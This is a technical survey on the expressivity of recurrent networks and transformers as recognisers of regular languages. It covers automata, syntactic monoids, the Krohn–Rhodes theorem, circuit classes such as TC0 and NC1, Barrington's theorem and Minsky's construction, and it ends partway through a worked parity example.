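# Recurrent networks and transformers as recognisers of regular languages

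## Finite automata, recurrent networks and transformers

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time, stores only its current state, and accepts or rejects when the string ends. The theory of these machines grew out of early work on neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of artificial neurons that resembled a finite-state machine, and in 1956 Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky developed the idea into the modern theory of regular languages, as Merrill (2021) recounts in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*. Kleene invented regular expressions to analyse what McCulloch and Pitts's networks could do.

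The same question now applies to two newer families, recurrent networks and transformers. Recurrent networks read a sequence symbol by symbol and update a state at each step. Transformers, on which most large language models are based, process all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Regular languages are a simple test for both, and they also occur in practice. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give the example of matching curly braces to a fixed depth in JSON, a common data format. They also point out that a software agent tracking its environment through a workflow is in effect simulating a finite automaton.

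### Deterministic finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts:

- an alphabet $\Sigma$, the finite set of symbols it can read;
- a finite set of states $Q$;
- a start state $q_0$ in $Q$;
- a transition function $\delta$, which gives the next state $\delta(q, \sigma)$ for each current state $q$ and symbol $\sigma$;
- a set $F$ of accepting states.

A simple finite automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. It has two states, *even* and *odd*, and *even* is both the start state and the only accepting state. Reading a 1 switches the state, while reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the string 1101, the automaton starts in *even*, moves to *odd* on the first 1, returns to *even* on the second, stays there on the 0, and moves to *odd* on the last 1, so it rejects the string. The automaton never stores the count itself, so it needs no more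 memory for a string of four million symbols than for a string of four.

By Kleene's theorem, DFAs and regular expressions describe exactly the same languages. For example, the expression $0^*(10^*10^*)^*$ describes the binary strings with an even number of 1s, where the star means "repeated any number of times, including none". Many simple languages are not regular. No DFA recognises the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, because the machine would have to store a number that can grow without limit.

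### Four running examples

One simple finite automaton reads the symbols "write 0", "write 1" and "ignore", and its state is the most recently written bit. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which each instruction (write, read or ignore) is followed by a bit, and the bit after a "read" must equal the bit after the latest "write". For example, "write 1, ignore 0" can be followed by "read 1" but not by "read 0".

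**Parity** is the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is even, as the automaton run by hand above does. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) compare it to a light switch, where 1 flips the switch and 0 does nothing. Changing any one symbol of the input changes the answer, whereas the last value written depends only on the latest write.

**Counting modulo 3** uses three states instead of two. Each 1 moves the automaton to the next state, returning to the first after the third, and the automaton accepts if it ends in the state where it began.

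**Swaps of five objects.** Five balls sit in five positions, and each symbol swaps the balls in two positions. There are ten such swaps and 120 possible arrangements, so an automaton that tracks all the balls has 120 states. It accepts if every ball ends in its starting position. The order of the symbols matters, since swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 moves the first ball to position 5, while the opposite order leaves it in position 3. The difficulty for a transformer comes from the way the swaps combine rather than from the number of states, since a counter modulo 120 has just as many states and is a much easier problem.

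Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal show that the structure of this last example also occurs in following a chess game from the start and end square of each move, running a program that reassigns variables, and keeping track of who holds which coin in a story. All of these are examples of state tracking, which means working out the current state of a system from a sequence of updates. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations of objects as its model task, partly because any other state-tracking problem in the same complexity class can be converted into one about permuting five or more objects.

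### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network represents each symbol by a vector and folds it into a state, which is also a vector. In the oldest common form, the Elman network, the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Here $t$ is the position in the string, $x_t$ is the vector for the symbol at that position, and $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ are the states before and after reading it, each a list of $d$ numbers. The matrix $W$ multiplies the old state, the matrix $U$ multiplies the new symbol's vector, and $b$ is a vector of constants. The function tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets $W$, $U$ and $b$, which are the same at every step. LSTMs and GRUs are later, more elaborate recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in the state, but they too compute $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ alone.

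An automaton's rule, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, has the same form as a recurrent network's update. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a recurrent network can simulate any finite automaton if its update can represent $\delta$.

Because tanh acts on the old state at every step, the Elman update is non-linear, and a computer has to work through the string in order. Many recent designs, including Mamba and DeltaNet, drop the non-linearity between states. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write the general form of a linear recurrence as

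$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{dec}(H_t, x_t).$$

The state $H_t$ is now a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The $n$ by $n$ transition matrix $A(x_t)$ multiplies the old state, and $B(x_t)$ is what the new symbol adds. The function dec, which usually contains a small feed-forward network, turns the state into the output $y_t$. Both $A$ and $B$ may depend on the symbol in complicated ways, but the update is linear in the old state, so hardware can combine many steps in parallel.

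A linear recurrence can compute parity with a single number $h$ as its state, starting at 0. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 changes it to $-h + 1$, so the transition matrix for a 1 is the scalar −1. The string 1101 produces the states 1, 0, 0, 1, the same as the automaton's. Grazzi and colleagues contrast this with the more obvious method of adding up all the 1s and taking the remainder modulo 2 at the end. That method also works in theory, but after $t$ symbols the running total can need $\log_2(t+1)$ bits, so it eventually outgrows any fixed amount of storage.

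### Causal attention

A transformer has no state to update. It starts with one vector per position, the sum of a vector for the symbol and a vector for the position, and passes these through a stack of layers. The only part of a layer that moves information between positions is attention. For position $i$, with "causal" meaning that $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions, one attention head computes

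$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q z_i)\cdot(W_K z_j)}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V z_j.$$

The vector $z_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $W_Q z_i$, a key $W_K z_i$ and a value $W_V z_i$, and $k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1, so $c_i$ is a weighted average of the values at positions up to $i$. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel and adds their results to $z_i$. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and layer normalisation rescales the vectors. The next layer repeats these steps with its own matrices. The transformer's depth is its number of layers, $L$, which does not change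 with the length of the string.

This mechanism is well suited to recovering the last value written, because a head can put nearly all its weight on the latest write and copy the value there. Parity is harder. Equal weights on all positions give the fraction of 1s, but in a string of length $n$ one extra 1 changes that fraction by only $1/n$, and the feed-forward network must still determine whether the count is odd or even.

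### Where each network keeps the past

However long the input, an Elman network stores only $d$ numbers and a linear recurrence $n$ times $d$, and any information the update leaves out of them is lost. A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier position, in every head of every layer, so its memory grows in proportion to the input and it doesn't have to summarise. But the number of sequential steps it performs is proportional only to its number of layers, $L$, whereas a non-linear recurrent network performs one sequential step per symbol. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put typical training contexts for language models at 64,000 to a million tokens, far more than any usual number of layers.

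A recurrent network with a suitable update can carry out an automaton's transition once per symbol, so for any regular language a single network can handle strings of every length. A transformer of fixed depth has to compute the final state from the stored past in the same few rounds of attention, however long the string is. This works for some regular languages but not for others, and such a transformer cannot track swaps of five objects unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Both results depend on conditions such as the number of bits per value, the form of the recurrence, and whether the transformer may take extra steps before it answers. The literature looks contradictory if these conditions are ignored. Some authors have proved that recurrent networks can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, and others that they can only simulate finite automata. Nowak,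 Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about arithmetic.

### Recognising a language at every length

Researchers turn either kind of network into a recogniser by adding a small output layer. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues compute $\sigma(w \cdot h_n + b)$ from the network's last vector $h_n$ and count a result of at least ½ as acceptance. Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The network recognises a language if, with one fixed set of parameters, it accepts every string in the language and rejects all others, whatever their length.

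In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) defend requiring a recogniser to work on strings of every length, even though real inputs always have some maximum. They argue that a maximum length makes every language finite, so many distinctions between classes of language disappear. They add that practical maximum lengths keep growing, and that limits derived for unbounded strings seem to show up on short ones. In experiments from 2020, for example, transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

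Some theorists require a network to classify strings by a margin, because a network might classify every string correctly while its output approaches the decision boundary as strings get longer. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) require the output before the logistic function to be at least some fixed $\xi > 0$ for strings in the language and at most $-\xi$ for the rest.

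### Existence, training and longer inputs

The question "Can a transformer do parity?" can mean whether suitable weights exist (expressivity), whether training finds them (learnability), or whether a network trained on short strings stays correct on longer ones (length generalisation). A failed training run does not settle expressivity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that the cause may be a rugged loss landscape or the absence of suitable weights.

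In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak found weights that let a transformer with layer normalisation represent parity, but in experiments training does not find such weights. Kövér and colleagues offer an explanation. In parity, flipping any one bit of a string changes its label. They proved that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function whose output hardly changes under such flips for many strings, so the weights for parity on long inputs occupy a region of zero volume in the space of all weights. Experiments in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) are consistent with this explanation. The loss landscape for parity grew steeper as the training strings got longer, while that for majority (are there more 1s than 0s?) barely changed.

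Recalling the last value written seems well suited to attention, and a two-layer transformer can represent the task. Yet in Liu and colleagues' flip-flop experiments, transformers learned it less reliably than a one-layer LSTM. The LSTM reached 100% accuracy in all 100 runs with a twentieth of the training samples used for the transformers. The transformers appeared perfect on data like their training data but made sporadic errors on rarer kinds of sequence. The best remedies cut these errors tenfold, but none removed them entirely.

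How well a network generalises to longer inputs can be hard to predict from the shape of the automaton. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from two very similar languages, $(ab+bbaa)^*$ and $(ab+aabb)^*$, where the plus sign means "or". The networks generalised very differently on the two when tested on lengths up to 150. Butoi and colleagues trained on lengths up to 40 and tested up to 500. On parity their best transformer scored 0.60, little better than guessing, while the best Elman network and the best LSTM scored 1.00. They report these scores as "expressivity", which slightly overstates what the experiment can establish. A high score from the best of 40 trained networks can show that good weights exist for the lengths tested, but a low score cannot show that none do.

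Without further theory, a perfect score up to length 500 proves nothing about length 5,000. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two transformers with a fixed number of bits per value must agree on all strings if they agree on all strings up to a certain length. But for transformers in general, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalising transformers in every case.

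### Recognisers and language models

A recogniser answers yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to each string, and it does so one symbol at a time. In the notation of Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*,

$$p(y_1 \cdots y_T) = p(\mathrm{EOS} \mid y_1 \cdots y_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1 \cdots y_{t-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of the next symbol given those before it, and EOS is a special symbol that marks the end of the string.

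Predicting the next symbol and recognising a language can require very different abilities. Consider a language model trained on strings with an even number of 1s. Both 0 and 1 are legal at every position, and parity determines only whether the string may end. A model that ignored parity could still predict most symbols about as well as possible, but it would be useless as a recogniser. One definition, however, counts a string as generated if the model gives each of its symbols at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$, and Strobl and colleagues cite a proof that any generator in this sense can become a recogniser.

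In a third set-up, the network outputs the automaton's state, or some other string, instead of a single yes-or-no answer. The choice of set-up can reverse a result. Even Pairs, one of Butoi and colleagues' test languages, consists of the binary strings whose first and last symbols match. An earlier study by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, which trained networks to map strings to strings, found that transformers did poorly on this task and recurrent networks did very well. When trained as recognisers, the transformers averaged 0.99 and the Elman networks 0.60. A yes-or-no label gives a network only one bit to learn from per string, so Butoi and colleagues also tried adding next-symbol prediction and language modelling to the training objective. Neither helped consistently, and training on the label alone worked best more often than any other objective.

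## Why some regular languages are harder than others

Tracking swaps of five objects is harder than counting modulo 120 because of how the symbols' effects combine, which algebra can describe exactly.

### Symbols as functions on the states

For a fixed symbol $\sigma$, the transition function gives a next state for every current state, so $\sigma$ defines a function from $Q$ to $Q$. A string also defines such a function, which applies the functions of its symbols in order. The transition monoid of an automaton is the set of all functions defined by strings, with composition as the operation, where $xy$ means "first $x$, then $y$". A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element. Here the identity is the function defined by the empty string, which leaves every state unchanged. An automaton with $|Q|$ states has at most $|Q|^{|Q|}$ such functions, so its transition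 monoid is finite even though there are infinitely many strings.

For the automaton that stores the last value written, there are three effects:

| First ↓, then → | ignore | write 0 | write 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ignore** | ignore | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 0** | write 0 | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 1** | write 1 | write 0 | write 1 |

Whenever the later symbol is a write, it alone determines the result. Parity has two effects:

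| First ↓, then → | keep | flip |
|---|---|---|
| **keep** | keep | flip |
| **flip** | flip | keep |

In parity, a second flip undoes the first, so a flip is its own inverse. A monoid in which every element has an inverse is a group, and the monoid for parity is the cyclic group $C_2$. A write has no inverse because it erases the old value.

The language $(ab)^*$ contains the empty string, $ab$, $abab$ and so on. Its automaton has a state $p$ that expects an $a$ (the start state and the only accepting one), a state $q$ that expects a $b$, and a dead state that it never leaves. Six effects are possible:

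| Effect | From $p$ | From $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| identity | $p$ | $q$ |
| $a$ | $q$ | dead |
| $b$ | dead | $p$ |
| $ab$ | $p$ | dead |
| $ba$ | dead | $q$ |
| $0$ (for example $aa$ or $bb$) | dead | dead |

Leaving out the identity and 0, they combine as follows:

| First ↓, then → | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $ba$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | $0$ | $ab$ | $0$ | $a$ |
| **$b$** | $ba$ | $0$ | $b$ | $0$ |
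| **$ab$** | $a$ | $0$ | $ab$ | $0$ |
| **$ba$** | $0$ | $b$ | $0$ | $ba$ |

### The syntactic monoid

Several automata can recognise the same language. A counter modulo 4 that accepts at 0 and 2 also recognises parity, but its transition monoid has four elements instead of two. To attach a monoid to the language itself, call two strings $u$ and $v$ equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes membership:

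$$u \sim_L v \iff \text{for all strings } x, y:\ (xuy \in L \Leftrightarrow xvy \in L).$$

The classes of equivalent strings form the syntactic monoid of $L$. For parity there are two classes, strings with an even number of 1s and strings with an odd number. The syntactic monoid is also the transition monoid of the smallest DFA for the language, and each of the three automata above is the smallest DFA for its language.

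A language is regular exactly when its syntactic monoid is finite. The language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's is not regular, because $a$, $aa$, $aaa$ and so on each need a different number of b's to complete them, so each represents a different element of the monoid.

One monoid divides another if it can be formed by taking part of the other and merging some of its elements. For instance, merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 turns the counter modulo 4 into parity. Nowak and colleagues use this relation to connect languages to machines, because the syntactic monoid of a language divides the transition monoid of every automaton that recognises it. If $C_2$ does not divide the monoid of a network's possible state changes, the network cannot recognise parity.

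### What happens under repetition

Writing a 1 twice has the same effect as writing it once. In $(ab)^*$, repeating $a$ gives $a, 0, 0, 0, \ldots$ and repeating $ab$ gives $ab$ every time. Repeating a flip alternates between flip and keep, and repeatedly incrementing a counter modulo 3 gives a cycle of period three.

A monoid is aperiodic if the powers of every element $x$ eventually stop changing, meaning that $x^n = x^{n+1}$ for some $n$. The monoids of last-value memory and $(ab)^*$ are aperiodic, but the monoid of parity is not.

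Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1965 that a regular language has a star-free expression if and only if its syntactic monoid is aperiodic, a theorem that *Rational Reductions and Regular Languages of Constant Circuit Complexity* (2026) restates. A star-free expression uses single symbols, union, concatenation and complement ("every string except these"), but no star. The language $(ab)^*$ is star-free even though it is usually written with a star. It consists of the strings that do not start with $b$, do not end with $a$, and contain neither $aa$ nor $bb$, and complement can express each of those conditions. Parity has no star-free expression.

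### Four nested classes

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) arranges regular languages in four nested classes and matches them to kinds of assignment in a computer program.

| Class | Kind of update | In a program | Logic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | write once | `let x = 4` | temporal logic of the past | has a 1 appeared yet? |
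| Aperiodic | overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | first-order logic | last value written, $(ab)^*$ |
| Soluble | count in cycles | `x = x + 5`, modulo a fixed number | first-order logic with modular counting | parity, counting modulo 3 |
| All regular | swap variables | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | monadic second-order logic | swaps of five objects |

A monoid $M$ is R-trivial if $xM = yM$ implies $x = y$, where $xM$ is the set of effects still reachable after $x$. Every change in such a monoid is irreversible. In the automaton for "has a 1 appeared yet?", the first 1 moves the state to *yes* and nothing moves it back. Last-value memory is not R-trivial, because "write 0" and "write 1" are different effects but the same two effects remain reachable after each.

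A monoid is soluble if every group inside it is soluble, meaning that the group can be built from cyclic counters. The groups of arrangements of three and four objects are soluble. For three objects, a counter modulo 3 and a counter modulo 2 can track the arrangement if the second controls the direction in which the first turns. For five objects, the 60 arrangements reachable by an even number of swaps form a group called $A_5$, which is not cyclic and does not break down into smaller groups. The group of all 120 arrangements, $S_5$, is therefore not soluble. A counter modulo 120 has as many states but is soluble, because it breaks down into counters modulo 2, 3 and 5.

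The logics define the same classes without reference to a machine. First-order formulas describe individual positions in a string, as in "some position holds a write 1, and no later position holds a write 0". Linear temporal logic, which uses operators such as "at some earlier position" and "until", has the same power, and its fragment with only the simple past operator defines the R-trivial languages. Modular counting adds conditions such as "the number of positions holding a 1 is divisible by 2". Monadic second-order logic adds sets of positions, which is enough to define every regular language, because a formula can use one set per state, containing the positions at which the automaton is in that state, to express that an accepting run exists.

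Word problems over aperiodic monoids also differ from other word problems in sensitivity, the number of input symbols that would alter the answer if changed. Their sensitivity grows more slowly than the length of the string, while that of all other word problems grows in proportion to the length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* includes a similar measurement on CruxEval, a collection of short Python programs with known inputs and outputs, counting the steps at which a changed variable could affect the final output. The programs clustered at very low and very high sensitivity, which suggests that cyclic updates matter in ordinary code, although high sensitivity in a single program run is only indirect evidence of a periodic monoid.

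### Building automata from resets and groups

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that two kinds of part are enough to build any finite automaton. One is $U_2$, the resettable memory from the first table above. The other is a simple group, meaning a group that does not break down into smaller ones, such as a counter modulo a prime number or $A_5$. The parts form a cascade, in which each part reads only the input symbol and the states of the parts before it.

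Consider a parity machine with a reset button. It reads 0, 1 and $r$, where 1 flips the state, 0 does nothing, and $r$ returns the state to *even*. Its transition monoid has four elements (keep, flip, set to even, set to odd). A cascade of two parts can replace it:

1. A counter $c$ modulo 2 adds 1 whenever the symbol is 1, and ignores resets.
2. A memory $m$ stores the current value of $c$ whenever the symbol is $r$, and otherwise keeps its value.

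The machine's state is $c - m$ modulo 2, the number of flips so far minus the number at the latest reset. On the string $1r1r1$ the cascade runs as follows:

| Symbol read | Counter $c$ | Memory $m$ | $c - m$ mod 2 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| $r$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| $r$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |

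The algebraic name for a cascade is the wreath product. If $N$ is the monoid of the part that comes first and $M$ that of the part it controls, the elements of $M \wr N$ are pairs $(f, n)$. Here $n$ is the effect on the first part, and $f(x)$ is the effect on the second part when the first is at $x$. Pairs combine by the rule

$$(f, n)(g, n') = (h, nn'), \qquad h(x) = f(x)\,g(xn).$$

In the example, the symbol 1 is the pair whose $f(x)$ is always "ignore" and whose $n$ adds 1. The symbol $r$ is the pair whose $g(x)$ is "write $x$" and whose $n'$ adds 0. Reading 1 and then $r$ therefore gives $h(x)$ = "write $x+1$", which puts the counter's new value in the memory and makes the difference zero.

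The cascade has four combinations of $c$ and $m$, while the original machine has two states. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem allows for extra states like these. Precisely, every finite monoid $M$ divides a wreath product $M_1 \wr \cdots \wr M_k$, where each $M_i$ is either $U_2$ or a simple group that divides $M$.

The parts a cascade needs determine the language's class. Aperiodic monoids need only copies of $U_2$, and soluble monoids need $U_2$ and counters modulo primes. Price Stiffler proved in 1973 that R-trivial monoids need only $U_1$, a memory that can change only once. The language $(ab)^*$, for example, needs no counter. A $U_2$ memory holds the previous symbol, starting with $b$, and a $U_1$ memory records an error if the next symbol matches it. The cascade accepts if it has recorded no error and the $U_2$ memory holds $b$.

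Liu and colleagues point out that the number of parts depends on the automaton, not on the length of the string. This makes the theorem useful for networks of fixed depth, since each part can become a block of layers.

### Circuits of constant and logarithmic depth

A Boolean circuit takes a string as bits and passes them through gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each circuit handles a single input length, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The classes below all limit the number of gates to a polynomial in $n$.

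- AC0 has constant depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has constant depth, and adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 has depth proportional to $\log n$, with gates that take at most two inputs.

Every problem in AC0 is in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is in NC1.

All regular languages are in NC1, because function composition is associative. A circuit can turn each symbol into the function it applies to the automaton's states, combine neighbouring functions in pairs, and repeat until one function remains. For 64,000 symbols this takes 16 rounds. Each combination is a lookup in a fixed finite table, which a constant number of gates can perform, so the circuit's size grows linearly with the length of the string.

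Constant-depth circuits can compute each part of a soluble automaton. To find the latest write, a circuit checks every position in parallel for a write with no write after it, which takes only AND, OR and NOT gates. To compute parity, it uses majority gates, padded with constant inputs, to test for every $k$ in parallel whether there are at least $k$ 1s. The count equals $k$ if it is at least $k$ and not at least $k+1$, and an OR over the odd values of $k$ gives the answer. A Krohn–Rhodes cascade has a fixed number of parts, so stacking these circuits keeps the depth constant. Every aperiodic language is therefore in AC0, and every soluble one is in TC0. Researchers proved in the early 1980s that parity is not in AC0, so majority gates add power here.

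*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* equates the aperiodic languages with the regular languages in AC0. For word problems the match is exact, but AC0 also contains regular languages that are not aperiodic, such as the strings of even length. Every symbol flips the state between *even* and *odd*, so the syntactic monoid is $C_2$, the same as for parity. Yet the circuits are trivial, because the circuit for each even length can always output 1 and the circuit for each odd length can always output 0. In the word problem for $C_2$, by contrast, the input may contain the identity element, so inputs of the same length can have different answers.

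David Barrington, Kevin Compton, Howard Straubing and Denis Thérien established in 1992 that the regular languages in AC0 are exactly the quasi-aperiodic ones, a result given in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026). A language is quasi-aperiodic if, for every length $t \geq 1$, the effects of the strings of length exactly $t$ contain no group with more than one element. The language of even-length strings meets this condition because all strings of length $t$ have the same effect. Parity does not, because the two strings of length 1 have the effects keep and flip, which together form $C_2$.

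### Barrington's theorem

In 1986 Barrington proved that the word problem for $S_5$ is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. Tracking five objects as they are rearranged is therefore as hard as evaluating any family of circuits of logarithmic depth.

The proof translates a circuit into a sequence of permutations. Each gate becomes a sequence whose combined effect is the identity if the gate outputs 0, and a chosen five-cycle (a permutation that moves five objects round in one loop) if it outputs 1. An input bit becomes a single instruction, which applies the five-cycle if the bit is 1 and does nothing otherwise. For a NOT gate, the proof takes the sequence for the gate's input and appends the inverse of the five-cycle. The combined effect is then the identity if the input is 1, and the inverse, which is also a five-cycle, if the input is 0.

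For an AND gate, suppose that the sequence $P$ has effect $\alpha$ when its gate outputs 1, and that $Q$ has effect $\beta$. The translation is the sequence

$$P\,Q\,P^{-1}\,Q^{-1}.$$

If either gate outputs 0, its sequence and that sequence's inverse both do nothing, and the remaining two cancel. If both output 1, the effect is $\alpha\beta\alpha^{-1}\beta^{-1}$, the commutator of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In $S_5$, the commutator of two five-cycles can also be a five-cycle. For example, if $\alpha$ sends $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 1$ and $\beta$ sends $1 \to 3 \to 5 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$, their commutator sends $1 \to 3 \to 2 \to 5 \to 4 \to 1$. Because the result is a five-cycle, it can feed into the next gate.

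Each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the sequence by at most four, so a circuit of depth $c \log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of at most $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ permutations, which is polynomial in $n$. Any five-cycle can be written as four swaps in a row, so the running example with swaps is just as hard.

The construction fails at the first AND gate when it uses a counter, because adding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and then subtracting both always gives zero. In any soluble group, nested commutators reduce to the identity after a fixed number of levels, so the method cannot simulate circuits whose depth grows without bound. Solubility also separates regular languages in general. Recognising a regular language is NC1-hard if its syntactic monoid contains a group that is not soluble.

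### The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as conjectured, Barrington's theorem implies that constant-depth majority circuits cannot track swaps of five objects. If the two classes are equal, these circuits can recognise every regular language. Soluble regular languages are in TC0 unconditionally, but the claim that no other regular languages are depends on the conjecture. Schützenberger's theorem, the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, and the results that all regular languages are in NC1 and that parity is not in AC0 do not depend on it.

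No one appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture by early December 2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproven. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) notes that no one has an explicit lower bound against TC0 circuits beyond a small constant depth.

AI systems have settled many open problems in complexity theory, but apparently not whether TC0 differs from NC1. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an internal OpenAI model, listed 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science on October 7, and none of their titles describes a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judged in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post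 on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

To separate TC0 from NC1, it would be enough to prove that an NC1-complete problem needs slightly more than a linear number of wires, the connections between gates. Specifically, majority-type circuits of depth $d$ would have to need at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to solve it, for every $c > 1$. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in a list of open problems last checked in August 2026, a bound of this form is known for parity, with $c \approx 2.41$. At depth 3, that is about $n^{1.07}$ wires, barely more than one per input bit.

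TC0 ≠ NC1 is widely believed, but widely believed conjectures can be false. Researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A refutation of TC0 ≠ NC1 would likewise remove the complexity-theoretic case that fixed-depth transformers cannot track five objects, but the theorems about R-trivial, aperiodic and soluble monoids would still hold.

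## How a recurrent network carries out an automaton's transitions

Recurrent networks can track swaps of five objects because a single layer of very simple units can compute the next state $\delta(q, \sigma)$ at each step. This holds whether or not TC0 differs from NC1.

Marvin Minsky gave the construction in his 1954 doctoral thesis, using the kind of unit McCulloch and Pitts had proposed. Two years later Kleene published his proof that networks of such units recognise exactly the regular languages. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) restates Minsky's construction for modern networks and extends it to probabilities.

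### Minsky's construction

The network is an Elman network with a threshold function $H$ in place of tanh:

$$h_t = H(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad H(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Early researchers chose the threshold function because it resembles the firing of a neuron. Networks rarely use it today because training by gradient descent needs a function with a useful slope.

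The vector $x_t$ is one-hot, meaning that it has a 1 in the place for the current symbol and 0 everywhere else. The network has one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol, so $|Q||\Sigma|$ units in all. The unit for $(q, \sigma)$ should output 1 when the automaton is in state $q$ and the last symbol was $\sigma$. Three settings achieve this:

- The recurrent matrix $W$ marks the states reachable from the current one. Its entry from unit $(q, \sigma)$ to unit $(q', \sigma')$ is 1 if $\delta(q, \sigma') = q'$, and 0 otherwise.
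- The input matrix $U$ marks the symbol read. Its entry from symbol $\sigma$ to unit $(q', \sigma')$ is 1 if $\sigma = \sigma'$, and 0 otherwise.
- Every entry of the bias $b$ is −1.

A unit $(q', \sigma')$ therefore receives a 1 from $W$ if $\sigma'$ would take the automaton from its current state to $q'$, and a 1 from $U$ if the symbol just read is $\sigma'$. After the bias is added, the unit's total is 1 if both conditions hold, 0 if only one does, and −1 if neither does, and only a total of 1 passes the threshold.

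For parity there are four units. In the order (even, 0), (even, 1), (odd, 0), (odd, 1), the matrices are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&0\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -1\\-1\\-1\\-1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two columns of $W$ are identical because both stand for the state *even*. From there a 0 leads to (even, 0) and a 1 leads to (odd, 1). The network starts at $h_0 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and processes the string 1101 as follows:

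| Symbol | $W h_{t-1}$ | $U x_t$ | Total with bias | $h_t$ | Unit with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (odd, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (even, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (even, 0) |
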